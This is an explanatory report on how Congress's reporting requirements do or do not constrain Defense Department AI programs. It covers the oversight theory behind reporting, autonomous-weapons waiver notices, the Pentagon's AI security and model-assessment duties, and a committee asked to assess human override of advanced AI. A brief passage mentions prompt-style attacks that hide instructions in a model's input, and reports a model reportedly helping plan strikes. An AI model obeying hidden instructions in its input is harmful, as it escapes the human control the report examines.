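# Do reports required by Congress constrain executive AI programs?

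## What a mandated report is and what it would mean for one to constrain a program

A mandated report is a document that a law or a congressional committee requires an executive agency to send to Congress. The US Congress has demanded such documents since the early Republic. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's in-house research agency, searched the laws passed in 2017 and 2018 by keyword and found 3,359 separate reporting requirements (*Congressionally Mandated Reports*, 2020). More than half were in four acts: two spending laws and two editions of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law. The true total is higher because a keyword search misses some requirements, and nobody keeps a complete list.

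An early example involving artificial intelligence is the NDAA for fiscal year 2019, which created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and required it to report repeatedly to Congress and the President. Whether such requirements limit what an executive AI program does depends on what happens to the reports after the law passes.

### Why Congress asks

Congress writes laws and funds programs, but agencies run the programs and know things about them that legislators don't. Political scientists call this a principal-agent problem. In *Abdication or Delegation*, McCubbins writes that a principal gives a task to an agent because the agent has expertise, but the same expertise makes the agent's work hard to judge.

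Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, argue that a legislature with the power to reward or punish an agency loses control of it only when legislators can't tell which one the agency deserves. They list three ways legislators can find out. Legislators can monitor the agency themselves, which takes up the time that delegation was meant to save. They can listen to outsiders, who have interests of their own. Or they can rely on the agency's own account, which a mandated report makes compulsory, though it comes from the people who know most and may least want to share what they know.

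Agency reports are often the first and most trusted source Congress has on an emerging issue, according to Richardson (2020). But the White House budget office often coordinates what agencies tell Congress, which gives the President a say. In some laws, Congress deliberately excludes the President by requiring an agency to report independently.

Congress also requires reports for less high-minded reasons. Members who disagree about giving an agency a new power may compromise by granting it with a duty to report. Pray (2005), in *Congressional Reporting Requirements*, cites former Representative Lee Hamilton, who called such duties "an easy out or a face-saving measure" for a member without the votes to pass something stronger. A requirement adopted for these reasons has served much of its political purpose once the bill passes, and possibly nobody is waiting for the report.

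### Kinds of reporting duty

Congress asks for information in several forms, and they differ in what they leave behind for anyone to check.

- A report in the narrow sense is a written account of what an agency has done, a plan for what it will do, or the results of a study.
- A briefing is a presentation to members or staff. A 2018 law, for instance, had the head of the Coast Guard brief two committees each year for three years on safety changes after the sinking of the cargo ship El Faro.
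- A notification is a short notice that must follow (or sometimes precede) a named event. The 2019 NDAA let the Navy Secretary waive a limit on how long a ship stays deployed overseas, provided the Secretary told the defense committees in writing when the deployment would end and why it needed to run longer.
- A certification is a signed statement that the agency has met a legal condition. Congress often bars spending until it has one.

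In a certification, a named official vouches for a claim that may turn out to be false. A briefing can be franker than any other form of report, but it may leave no text for an auditor to check against the facts.

Reports also differ in timing. One-time reports were the largest category in the Congressional Research Service's count, and most recurring reports were annual or quarterly. Contingent reports are due when a specified event occurs, so a single provision may produce no documents or dozens. This suits fast-moving programs because Congress is notified when something happens rather than on an annual cycle. But the event often takes place inside the agency, and the Congressional Research Service points out that congressional staff may not know when to expect such a report. If an official may waive a safety test and must then notify Congress, the lack of a notice could mean that nobody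 waived the test or that someone waived it without notifying Congress.

Reporting requirements also differ in their legal source. Some are in statute, and others are in committee report language, meaning instructions in the report that explains a bill. These instructions are not law, but agencies usually follow them because they know the same committees will handle their programs again next year.

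Statutory reporting requirements and those in committee language may differ less in force than they appear to. When Pray wrote, no agency had openly refused to comply with a statutory reporting requirement, and no court had ruled on whether a particular one was constitutional. He thought a court could probably hear such a case but would have no formal means of making a President prepare the report. He saw Congress's leverage in its control of money, which it can also use to enforce committee language.

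### Who asks, who answers and who checks

Most reports that Congress requires from the military go to four committees, which defense laws call the "congressional defense committees". The House and Senate Armed Services Committees write the NDAA, which sets defense policy and authorizes programs. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees provide the money.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), an audit agency outside the executive branch, also checks agencies' work for Congress. Some laws send an agency's report to GAO as well as to the committees and require GAO to assess it. Inspectors general work within the executive departments, with mandates from Congress to look for waste, fraud and abuse.

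The Department of Defense (DOD) answers these reporting requirements. The administration also calls it the Department of War, although formally changing the name requires an act of Congress. DOD set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center as its lead AI office in 2018. In December 2021, the Deputy Secretary ordered a successor office under a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), who reported directly to the Deputy Secretary. In August 2025, a new Deputy Secretary placed the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion".

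On November 13, 2026, DOD renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office and said that existing programs would continue, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Vincent (2026) explains in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new vocabulary comes from a presidential order and does not alter existing law. The new name therefore doesn't end any duty that Congress gave the CDAO.

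Vincent also found that the office's website now lists only two officials, fewer than earlier versions did. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, DOD's flagship AI software for command and control. Reporting laws usually require a particular official to submit the report, but that official depends on program managers for the facts, and a committee following up on a late report or one with little detail would want to know who those managers are.

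### Police patrols and fire alarms

Mandated reports are one part of congressional oversight. The best-known account of how that oversight works, McCubbins and Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), distinguishes two strategies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency activity on its own initiative and aims to find and discourage violations. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) gives the annual budget hearings as an example. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions and raise complaints, and then responds to those complaints. The manual's example is the 2014 scandal over waiting times at veterans' hospitals, which the press and an inspector general exposed before Congress investigated and legislated.

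Legislators have good reason to prefer alarms. McCubbins notes that alarms save time, that a complaint usually comes from a constituent who cares about the problem, and that the member who fixes it can take the credit. On this view, a Congress that rarely patrols may still be in control. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) finds that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than earlier scholarship had considered, so patrols may also be more common than people thought.

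Reports fit this scheme awkwardly. An annual report resembles a patrol because it arrives on a fixed schedule, but the agency under review decides what Congress sees. Lupia and McCubbins count an agency's own signals as fire alarms, because the legislator is waiting for an informed party to speak. A contingent notification fits that description best, since it requires the agency to raise the alarm about itself.

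Relying on an agency to report on itself is weak oversight if no one else can pull a fire alarm, and in military AI few people can. Fire alarms depend on outsiders who can see what is going on. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 gives them much of that view in civilian regulation by requiring agencies to announce proposed rules and take comments, but it exempts military functions from this procedure. A veteran notices a long wait for an appointment, but hardly anyone outside the program would notice a fault in a classified targeting tool, so Congress depends more on DOD's own account. Publishing the reports would help, but agencies often don't have to publish them unless Congress says so. Congress included a general publication rule in its 2018 spending law, with an exception for anything that would compromise national security.

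### Five tests

To say that a report constrains a program is to say that officials build, buy, field or stop something differently because of it. That claim holds only if the report passes five tests:

1. The report arrives.
2. It arrives in time, meaning before the decision it bears on, such as a vote on next year's defense bill or the fielding of a system.
3. It is accurate and complete.
4. Someone with power reads it: a member, or a staffer working for one, who can affect the program's budget or legal authority.
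5. The program changes as a result, in a way that it would not have changed anyway.

Even the first is hard to check. Pray recounts that GAO tried around 1980 to count the reports Congress required but failed because no system tracked the requirements or the submissions. Drafters who want a timely report face a trade-off in setting the deadline. A calendar date is predictable, but the agency loses working time if the bill passes late. A deadline of 180 days after enactment protects that time, but late passage then delays the report, perhaps until after the vote it should have informed.

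Accuracy depends on incentives, which Lupia and McCubbins model. An informed speaker, which may be the agency, tells a legislator whether a proposed policy is better or worse for her than the existing one. With probability *v* a verifier reveals the truth, and a speaker caught lying incurs a penalty *t*. The expected penalty for a lie is therefore *t* × *v*. If the penalty is 10 and the chance of exposure is one in ten, any lie worth more than 1 to the speaker still benefits the speaker. If the chance rises to one in two, the lie has to be worth more than 5. As the expected penalty rises, the legislator can therefore rule out small lies before large ones.

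In the model, a speaker can also be credible because he wants the same outcome as the legislator and so has little reason to mislead her. She can also learn more from an action that burdens the speaker than from words alone. If none of these conditions holds, she learns nothing from the message. The theoretical case for having GAO check agency reports is that an auditor raises *v*.

A report may also go unread. A House task force on foreign aid, which Hamilton led in the late 1980s, concluded that many of the reports it examined were "too voluminous to be read". A report sent to "Congress" generally goes to a single committee in each chamber, which may not be the one interested in it.

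The last test is probably the hardest. Feinstein argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that oversight gets its force from an implicit threat of legislative sanctions, and sanctions require votes. McCubbins observes that overturning an agency's decision by law requires both chambers to agree, plus either the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. An agency can often preserve its decision by satisfying just one chamber or the President, which gives considerable protection to an AI program the President favors. Congress has more leverage through funding, which it can decline to provide.

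A report must pass all five tests to constrain a program. Even an accurate report cannot inform a vote if it arrives too late or no one reads it. Suppose, for illustration, that a report has an 80% chance of passing each test once it has passed the ones before. Its chance of passing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If any one of the chances is zero, so is the product. Lupia and McCubbins treat deterrence the same way, multiplying the chance of catching a liar, the chance of punishing one who is caught, and the size of the penalty.

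Timeliness is a matter of degree, since a report that misses one year's defense bill may still inform the next. A missing report can also alert a committee that something is wrong, if someone there is keeping track.

### Changing course before any report exists

One way around the chain is that officials who know they will have to report may act differently from the start. McCubbins calls this the "law of anticipated reactions". Bureaucrats know roughly what Congress will tolerate, and they stay within those limits because they could lose their programs or their careers if they overstep. The Congressional Research Service similarly says that notifications may discourage an agency from doing things that would provoke a legislative response.

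Suppose an official may waive a testing rule for an AI system but must send the defense committees a written justification within 30 days. Using the waiver now requires a signed memo and perhaps an unpleasant hearing, so the official may decide that running the test is easier. The reporting requirement has then changed the program, even though Congress receives no report. The official may also interpret the rule so that no waiver is necessary. In that case Congress still receives no report, and the system goes untested.

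The anticipation effect doesn't need any particular report to succeed, but it does depend on officials believing that the chain usually works. Officials who have seen reports go unread for years have little to fear from the next one. Self-evaluation, which the Congressional Research Service's manual lists as a possible benefit of reporting, is a partial exception. A program office that must count its own system failures might learn from the count even if no one in Congress reads it.

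The size of these effects is hard to measure because a waiver that nobody sought leaves no record. If Congress receives no notifications in a year, the duty to notify may have deterred every waiver, no one may have needed one, or officials may have granted several without reporting them.

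## What Congress has ordered the Pentagon to report about AI

Congress already requires waiver notices like the one in that example. Since December 2025, DOD has had to notify the defense committees whenever it waives its own review rules for an autonomous weapon. The table lists that duty and seven others from the NDAAs for fiscal years 2024 to 2026. It leaves out some that the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) mentions, such as a yearly review of Cyber Command's investments in AI.

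| NDAA and section | Trigger or deadline | Required content | Form | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024, 251 | 30 days after a change to Directive 3000.09 | What changed and why | Notice or briefing | None known |
| FY2025, 1066 | Yearly from December 31, 2025 | Lists of lethal autonomous weapons approved, waived from review, under review and not approved | Unclassified, classified annex allowed | December 31, 2029 |
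| FY2026, 1061 | 30 days after a waiver under Directive 3000.09 | Reason, description of the weapon, expected duration | Unclassified, classified annex allowed | None |
| FY2026, 1512 | August 31, 2026 | AI security practices, risks, gaps and remedies | Report, classification not specified | One-time |
| FY2026, 1513 | June 16, 2026 | Progress on security rules for AI contractors | Status update | One-time |
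| FY2026, 1533 | 30 days after each of four steps in assessing AI models | Progress in carrying out the section | Briefings, later yearly reports | Team ends December 31, 2030; reports on its successor run three more years |
| FY2026, 1534 | August 1, 2026 | Goals of a task force on AI "sandboxes" (isolated systems for experiments) | Briefing | Task force ends January 1, 2030 |
| FY2026, 1535 | January 31, 2027 | Findings of the AI Futures Steering Committee | Unclassified and public, classified annex allowed | Committee ends December 31, 2027 |

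### Directive 3000.09 and its waivers

The first three duties concern autonomous weapons, and all of them depend on Directive 3000.09, a policy that DOD wrote and can change. DOD issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The directive doesn't ban lethal autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves once activated, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can meet that standard by studying the situation and deciding to launch the weapon, which may then choose its own targets.

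The directive also sets testing rules. A weapon has to work in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, and it has to finish an attack within the time and area its operator intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must stop the attack or ask the operator for more input. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, DOD has to test it again.

The systems that the directive covers need approval from senior officials twice, in addition to the ordinary weapons review. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a system before formal development. The same officials must approve it again before fielding, except that the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Deputy Secretary can waive this senior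 review for "urgent military need".

Section 251, the oldest of the three duties, covers changes to the directive itself. DOD has 30 days after a change to tell the defense committees what it changed and why. The Congressional Research Service calls this a notification, while *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI, calls it a briefing. Either way, Congress may learn of a change only after DOD has made it.

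A year later, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* required a yearly account of individual weapons. It calls for a comprehensive report on "approval and deployment", but none of the four lists it requires is a list of deployments. The committees would learn that senior officials had approved a weapon, and when, but not whether anyone had used it. DOD also doesn't have to report test results, accidents or the reasons for its decisions. The section doesn't define a lethal autonomous weapon either, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

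The list of weapons not approved may be the most useful of the four. If it stays empty for years, either program managers submit only sound proposals or the review approves unsound ones, and a committee could reasonably ask which is true.

DOD had to submit the first of these reports to the committees by December 31, 2025, and must submit the second by the end of this month. The section doesn't require DOD to publish them. In the March 2026 update of its primer, the Congressional Research Service still wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed such weapons or was developing them. This suggests that three months after the due date, the first report had added little to what the public knew. DOD may still have met the deadline, since it may have sent the committees the lists with the sensitive entries in a classified annex. DOD usually says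 little about this subject. A spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) said that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

The third duty is permanent. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* wrote the waiver notice into the main body of military law. It also extended the yearly lists to cover legal reviews under the directive, including waivers of those reviews. DOD must explain each waiver, describe the weapon and say how long it expects the waiver to last.

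But the notice can arrive up to 30 days after the waiver. Officials waive the review because they want a weapon urgently, so troops could be using it before the committees hear about the waiver. Basumallik and colleagues point out that DOD also doesn't have to tell Congress if a waiver outlasts its expected duration. An old waiver might not reappear in the yearly reports either, because each report after the first covers only the time since the last one. Their July 2026 commentary doesn't mention DOD sending any waiver notices.

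### The order to rewrite the directive

A larger weakness is that DOD controls the rules that trigger the notices. If a new version of the directive dropped the senior review for some class of weapon, officials would have no review to waive, so Congress would receive no waiver notices for that class. The yearly lists would shrink too. DOD would still have to explain the change to Congress in a section 251 notice, the simplest of the three reports, so Congress could see why the other two covered less.

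On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review of the directive every year after that. By early December there was no clear public sign of a new version. DOD may be late, or it may have issued one without announcing it, in which case it had to notify Congress within 30 days.

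NSPM-11 also requires reports, but they go to the White House. It tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or materially alter an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year and must report it in writing within 30 days, the same period as in section 1061. The report goes to two presidential assistants, one for science and technology and one for national security. The memorandum doesn't mention Congress, so legislators would have to ask which AI companies had received exceptions.

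Members of Congress don't always get answers by asking. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes a June 12 letter from Senator Ruben Gallego to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego asked how the revised policy would protect troops, allies and civilians, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new DOD office, had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He requested answers by June 26. About a week after he sent the letter, he had heard nothing back, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, though his deadline had not yet passed.

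A defense official did give a statement to NOTUS, a news outlet, saying the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. This is hard to reconcile with the policy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in DOD policy. The Congressional Research Service's account of the current version uses "human out of the loop" as another name for the fully autonomous weapons that the directive allows. A legislator who relied on the official's statement would have misunderstood what DOD permits.

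### Security reports and model assessments

The other duties in the FY2026 law cover more than weapons. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave DOD 180 days to adopt a security policy for all its AI. The policy must address attacks such as tampering with a model, stealing it, or hiding instructions in its input. DOD also had to review its practices and report the results by August 31, 2026.

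Congress asked DOD for a fairly self-critical report. DOD must identify gaps in its defenses and assess the risks of the AI software it has authorized and the software its people use without authorization, including models from foreign countries of concern. It must also say what new legal powers or money it needs. But the report goes only to the two Armed Services Committees, so the appropriators who would fund any fixes don't automatically receive it. No outside auditor has to check it. The section doesn't require publication either, so the lack of a public report after August 31 is weak evidence about whether the committees received it.

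According to Basumallik and colleagues, Section 1513 requires DOD to write security standards for contractors that cover insider threats, corrupted training data and tampering, and to apply them through its procurement rules. DOD must weigh the harm of slowing AI development against the benefit of reducing risk. They expect DOD to favor speed, given its January 2026 AI strategy, and think Congress may have to be "dogged" in reviewing the status update due on June 16. They don't say whether DOD delivered the update or whether the sandbox task force had begun work by its April deadline.

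The most ambitious of these provisions is the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). It orders DOD to form a team under the CDAO to decide how the department should assess AI models. DOD has four deadlines:

- form the team by June 1, 2026;
- name offices to lead on particular uses of AI by January 1, 2027;
- finish the assessment framework by June 1, 2027;
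- assess every "major" AI system by January 1, 2028.

DOD must brief the defense committees within 30 days of completing each step. Basumallik and colleagues like this arrangement because AI changes quickly and regular briefings give Congress a chance to redirect the team. But the 30 days run from completion, so a missed deadline doesn't trigger a briefing. If DOD formed the team on June 1, it owed a briefing by July 1, but if it never formed the team, it owed no briefing on that step. The committees would have to notice for themselves that no briefing had come, and public accounts don't settle whether the team exists.

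The briefings also cover only DOD's progress in carrying out the section. In early 2028, DOD could satisfy the wording by telling the committees that it had assessed all its major systems, without saying which ones did badly.

Congress gave DOD long deadlines and let it set the standards. In *Five AI policy wins in the NDAA*, ARI, an advocacy group that says it helped the section survive the final negotiations, expects the team's work to provide "essential institutional guardrails". Basumallik and colleagues are more doubtful. They accept that standards written into law can go out of date, but they think Congress could have given more guidance on vague terms such as "governance structures". They also note that companies release new frontier models many times a year, while DOD has two years to complete its first required assessments.

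### What the word "major" leaves out

A system counts as major under section 1533 only if it meets three conditions. It must be part of, or materially affect, an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. At least 500 people in the Defense Department must use it each year. It must also support military operations, training or planning, or the department's own functions, such as administration. Congress excluded any system used solely for research, development, testing or evaluation that the department has not deployed for operational use.

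The threshold for the mandatory assessment is based on how many people operate a system, not how many it affects. A tool that recommends bombing targets to 40 analysts therefore falls outside it, however many strikes the tool influences, while a personnel system with 600 users and sensitive records could fall inside. The threshold may also become less useful as AI agents take over more of the work, because one operator can direct many agents and the definition doesn't say whether an agent is a user. It also doesn't say how to count when several small products run on the same model.

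Because of the research exclusion, Congress has no right under this section to hear about tests before deployment, when the results could still stop a bad system. Once a system enters operational use, the exclusion no longer applies, but the 500-user threshold still does. A model could therefore go from a test range to a small combat unit without ever needing the assessment.

Basumallik and colleagues grant that DOD needs some cutoff to make the work manageable, but they worry that this one may leave out DOD's most advanced AI, where the stakes are highest and monitoring is hardest. The most powerful systems might well have only a few users. They add that the section doesn't make clear how far the framework governs smaller systems. The team must write a framework for the models DOD currently uses, which could include small ones, but only major systems have a deadline for assessment.

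Other duties fill part of the gap. The section 1066 lists should include a lethal autonomous weapon with 50 operators. But Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover cyber capabilities or systems that aren't weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. So none of these duties that apply to particular systems covers an AI hacking tool used by a small team, or the targeting tool with 40 analysts.

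### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Congress also wanted DOD to think about AI that doesn't exist yet. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025), that would have required DOD to set up the committee by April 1, 2026. The defense law, the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), kept that deadline but renamed the committee. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead it, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the military services, several under secretaries and the CDAO.

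The committee's report is due on January 31, 2027. It must cover:

- a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any existing system;
- a forecast of the technologies that could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI);
- the likely course of adversaries' AI, and ways to defend against it;
- the effects of putting advanced AI into DOD's networks;
- a strategy for adopting such AI, with safeguards for human decision-making, measurable goals, and an assessment of whether humans could override it.

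The law doesn't define AGI. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, says people commonly understand it as AI that could automate most jobs requiring human thinking. The word "existing" is also ambiguous. If it means existing when the committee reports, the policy could leave out the strongest models DOD already uses. Those models don't need an assessment under section 1533 until 2028, if they qualify at all.

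Basumallik and colleagues think a committee like this could make a difference. Programs inside the Pentagon compete for money and its leaders' attention, and a report required by Congress gives senior officials a reason to spend time on a subject they might otherwise neglect. DOD has used similar committees to spur action on software modernization and autonomous systems.

They also describe how the committee could fail. Such committees sometimes serve mainly to signal concern to Congress. The law requires only one report and a meeting every three months, so the committee might meet just three or four times before the report is due. It has no staff or budget of its own. Busy members may send subordinates with less authority, who could write a report that meets the legal requirement but puts off the hard disagreements. After January, the committee continues for 11 more months but owes no further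 reports.

The law sets no quorum and doesn't require members to attend in person, so they can send subordinates. Congress would learn more about DOD's priorities from a committee that took hours of the Vice Chairman's time than from one attended by subordinates.

As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material showing whether DOD had set up the committee by April 1 or whether it had met. If DOD has announced either since then, the announcement isn't easy to find. DOD doesn't have to announce either event, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that they didn't happen. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days. According to the commentary, sustained interest from even a few members of Congress could keep the work moving.

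Seven months before the steering committee's report was due, some in the House proposed another body. Their amendment, filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, would have had the CDAO run an "AGI Preparedness Initiative".

Unlike sections 1061, 1066, 1512 and 1533, section 1535 orders DOD to publish the unclassified part of its report. Outsiders will be able to see in February whether the report exists and whether it contains the measurable goals the law requires.

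### How Congress learned about military AI in 2026

None of the eight duties required DOD to tell Congress about the year's best-known military AI dispute. In January, Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

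Basumallik and colleagues say Directive 3000.09 featured prominently in the dispute. That makes sense, because without the vendor's own limits, DOD's policy becomes one of the main remaining checks on how the military uses a model in a weapon. But the contract negotiation triggered no report, because it wasn't a waiver, a weapons review or a change to the directive. By late March the Congressional Research Service had written Congress a separate note on the dispute, which gave members an analysis that didn't depend on DOD reporting.

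The use of AI in the Iran war is a more serious omission. NOTUS describes reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation. The use of such models to identify targets came under scrutiny after US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school, which outdated data had reportedly labeled a military facility. That account doesn't establish that AI caused the mistake, and the existing reporting duties would do little to help a legislator find out whether it did. A model that helps people choose targets isn't a weapon, so the waiver notices and the yearly weapons lists don't cover it. Section 1533 might eventually cover it, if the tool has enough users, but DOD has until 2028 to assess it and doesn't have to share the result.

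News of DOD's reorganization also came through other channels. In a speech on September 30, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the military's drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). In December, Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) made public the deadlines for setting it up. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already proposed a robotics and autonomous systems command of its own in June.

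DOD may have briefed some members privately about any of these events, which would leave no public record. The public record shows legislators reacting to news, speeches and a published presidential memorandum. Liang attributes the Senate's wave of AI bills in mid-2026 to unease about the administration's changes to Pentagon AI policy. This fits what McCubbins and Schwartz call fire-alarm oversight, since a company and the press raised the concerns.

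### The bill for fiscal year 2027

The next NDAA could close some of these gaps, but its progress has had little to do with AI. The House passed its version 216 to 212 on July 22. Most Democrats voted against it, citing the Iran war, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). House leaders also arranged to attach a disputed bill on voter identification. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed 50 to 46 eight days earlier, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Senator Tim Kaine, quoted in NOTUS's *Senate Democrats Filibuster Defense Bill to Protest Iran War and Budget Hike*, said Democrats would not take up a defense bill without a significant discussion of the war.

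The NDAA was apparently still not law in mid-November. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the spending bill that the committee printed that month, cites the NDAA by its Senate bill number. That isn't unusually late, since Congress enacted last year's NDAA on December 18.

Liang finds that the House version is less detailed on autonomous weapons than the Senate version and defers more to the Pentagon. The House text gives DOD a year after enactment to update its policy, including Directive 3000.09. The new policy would have to preserve human commanders' responsibility for the use of force and include procedures to identify who authorizes, supervises and ends each use.

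The Senate committee's version would put the directive's review process into law, so that DOD could no longer remove it by rewriting its own policy. It would require weapons to allow human supervision and intervention, and to record the data and logic used to select targets. Investigators could check those records after a bad strike. The committee would also ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

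Much of the checking would fall to DOD's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Senate text doesn't directly address waivers. If the new law didn't allow them, the Pentagon would have little to report under section 1061. If it did, the notices would matter more than they do now, because each would describe a departure from a standard that Congress itself had set.

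There is a case against writing so much into law. Senator Rounds, who proposed the AGI committee, told NOTUS that new technology can make an AI policy outdated within six months. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision of the directive as a Pentagon official, said he trusts the military to care about reliability and is less worried about the rewrite. He still thought Congress could make a difference by putting human judgment about the use of force into law.

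The Senate's most important addition to reporting is an incident repository, in which DOD would have to record system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. None of the eight existing duties specifically requires DOD to report these. According to NOTUS, the bill would also make DOD report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. Basumallik and colleagues describe the incident provisions in the two chambers' bills as reporting "within DOD". Whether the committees receive the incident records automatically or have to ask for them will depend on the final wording.

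## How the Pentagon turns a legal requirement into a report

Before DOD can answer any of these requirements, someone there has to find it in the law and decide which office should respond. GAO's *Defense Management* (2022) is the fullest public account of how this works. Congress ordered the audit in the NDAA for fiscal year 2021 after growing unhappy with the process.

GAO interviewed officials from 11 DOD components (military services and major offices) that together accounted for more than 80 percent of the department's reporting requirements in fiscal year 2020. It also read DOD's guidance, reform plans and cost estimates. Most of its figures on delay and error are officials' own estimates, because GAO didn't time a sample of reports. The audit covered only unclassified reports and briefings, so it left out the classified annexes where DOD may put the most sensitive facts about AI weapons.

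DOD counted 513 new reporting requirements in fiscal year 2000 and 1,429 in fiscal year 2020. These totals include briefings and requests in committee report language. Congress imposed the eight AI duties described above over three years, so they are a tiny share of the requirements DOD has to sort through.

Each requirement goes through six steps. DOD identifies it, assigns it to a component, drafts the report, reviews it, delivers it and closes the record.

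### Finding the duty and choosing an office

The Office of the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Legislative Affairs runs the process. *DoD Policy for Congressional Authorization and Appropriations Reporting Requirements* (2008) sets the rules and requires the office to identify every reporting duty in the defense acts and the committee reports that accompany them. Elizabeth Field, the GAO director responsible for the audit, told Federal News Network that one person did this by hand.

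Legislative Affairs officials told GAO that identifying the duties and assigning them could take three to six months. Meanwhile, the components search the same laws for duties that are likely to be theirs. Officials from seven of the 11 components said this took them days or weeks. GAO called the two searches duplicative, though component officials said the overlap helps DOD catch everything.

Legislative Affairs also often assigns reports to the wrong office, according to component officials. Officials at one component thought more than 90 percent of assignments were correct. Those at three others said they typically contested 10 to 20 percent, 10 to 25 percent, and 25 to 50 percent of theirs. Officials blamed ambiguous wording in the laws, unclear congressional intent, and uncertainty within DOD about which office was best placed to answer.

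AI reporting requirements look prone to this problem. A notice about an autonomous weapon could plausibly fall to the policy office, an acquisition office or the military service that wants the weapon. The recent reorganization of DOD's lead AI office probably makes the problem worse.

Components and Legislative Affairs usually settle these disputes by email, and DOD's tracking system records only the outcome. One official told GAO that when two offices are listed for the same requirement, it may be unclear whether the listing is a mistake or both must contribute. Under the 2008 instruction, when a report is reassigned, one of the two offices must draft an interim report so that DOD can meet the deadline. A committee may therefore receive an interim report on the due date from an office that has barely started work.

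### What is left of a 180-day deadline

If a law requires a report 180 days after enactment and Legislative Affairs takes four months to assign it, the office writing it has about 60 days for drafting and clearance. If assignment takes three months, the office has about 90 days. If it takes six, the report is due about when the office is officially told to write it.

The fiscal year 2026 NDAA became law on December 18, 2025, and DOD's update on security rules for AI contractors was due 180 days later, on June 16. At the four-month pace, the responsible office would have received its assignment in mid-April, about two months before the deadline. An office that had found the duty for itself in early January would have had more than five months. A component therefore has much more time if it reads the law on its own initiative and correctly guesses that it will get the job. Any time it spends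 disputing the assignment also counts against the 180 days.

Notices with short deadlines are even harder to deliver on time in the first months of a new law. If an official had waived the review of an autonomous weapon in early January 2026, the 30-day notice would have been due in early February, possibly before Legislative Affairs had assigned the duty to anyone. This problem is mostly limited to those first months, since the duty is permanent and DOD shouldn't have to reassign it every year.

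### Tracking and drafting

DOD's main tracking system is the Congressional Hearings and Reporting Requirements Tracking System, or CHARRTS. It was more than 20 years old when GAO reviewed it. Legislative Affairs staff entered a "card" for each requirement, with its legal citation and due date.

CHARRTS didn't connect to the systems that components used for their daily work. The Army and the Joint Staff used one system, the Navy another, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense a third. Officials copied requirements from CHARRTS into their own systems by hand, and five of the 11 components also kept a spreadsheet.

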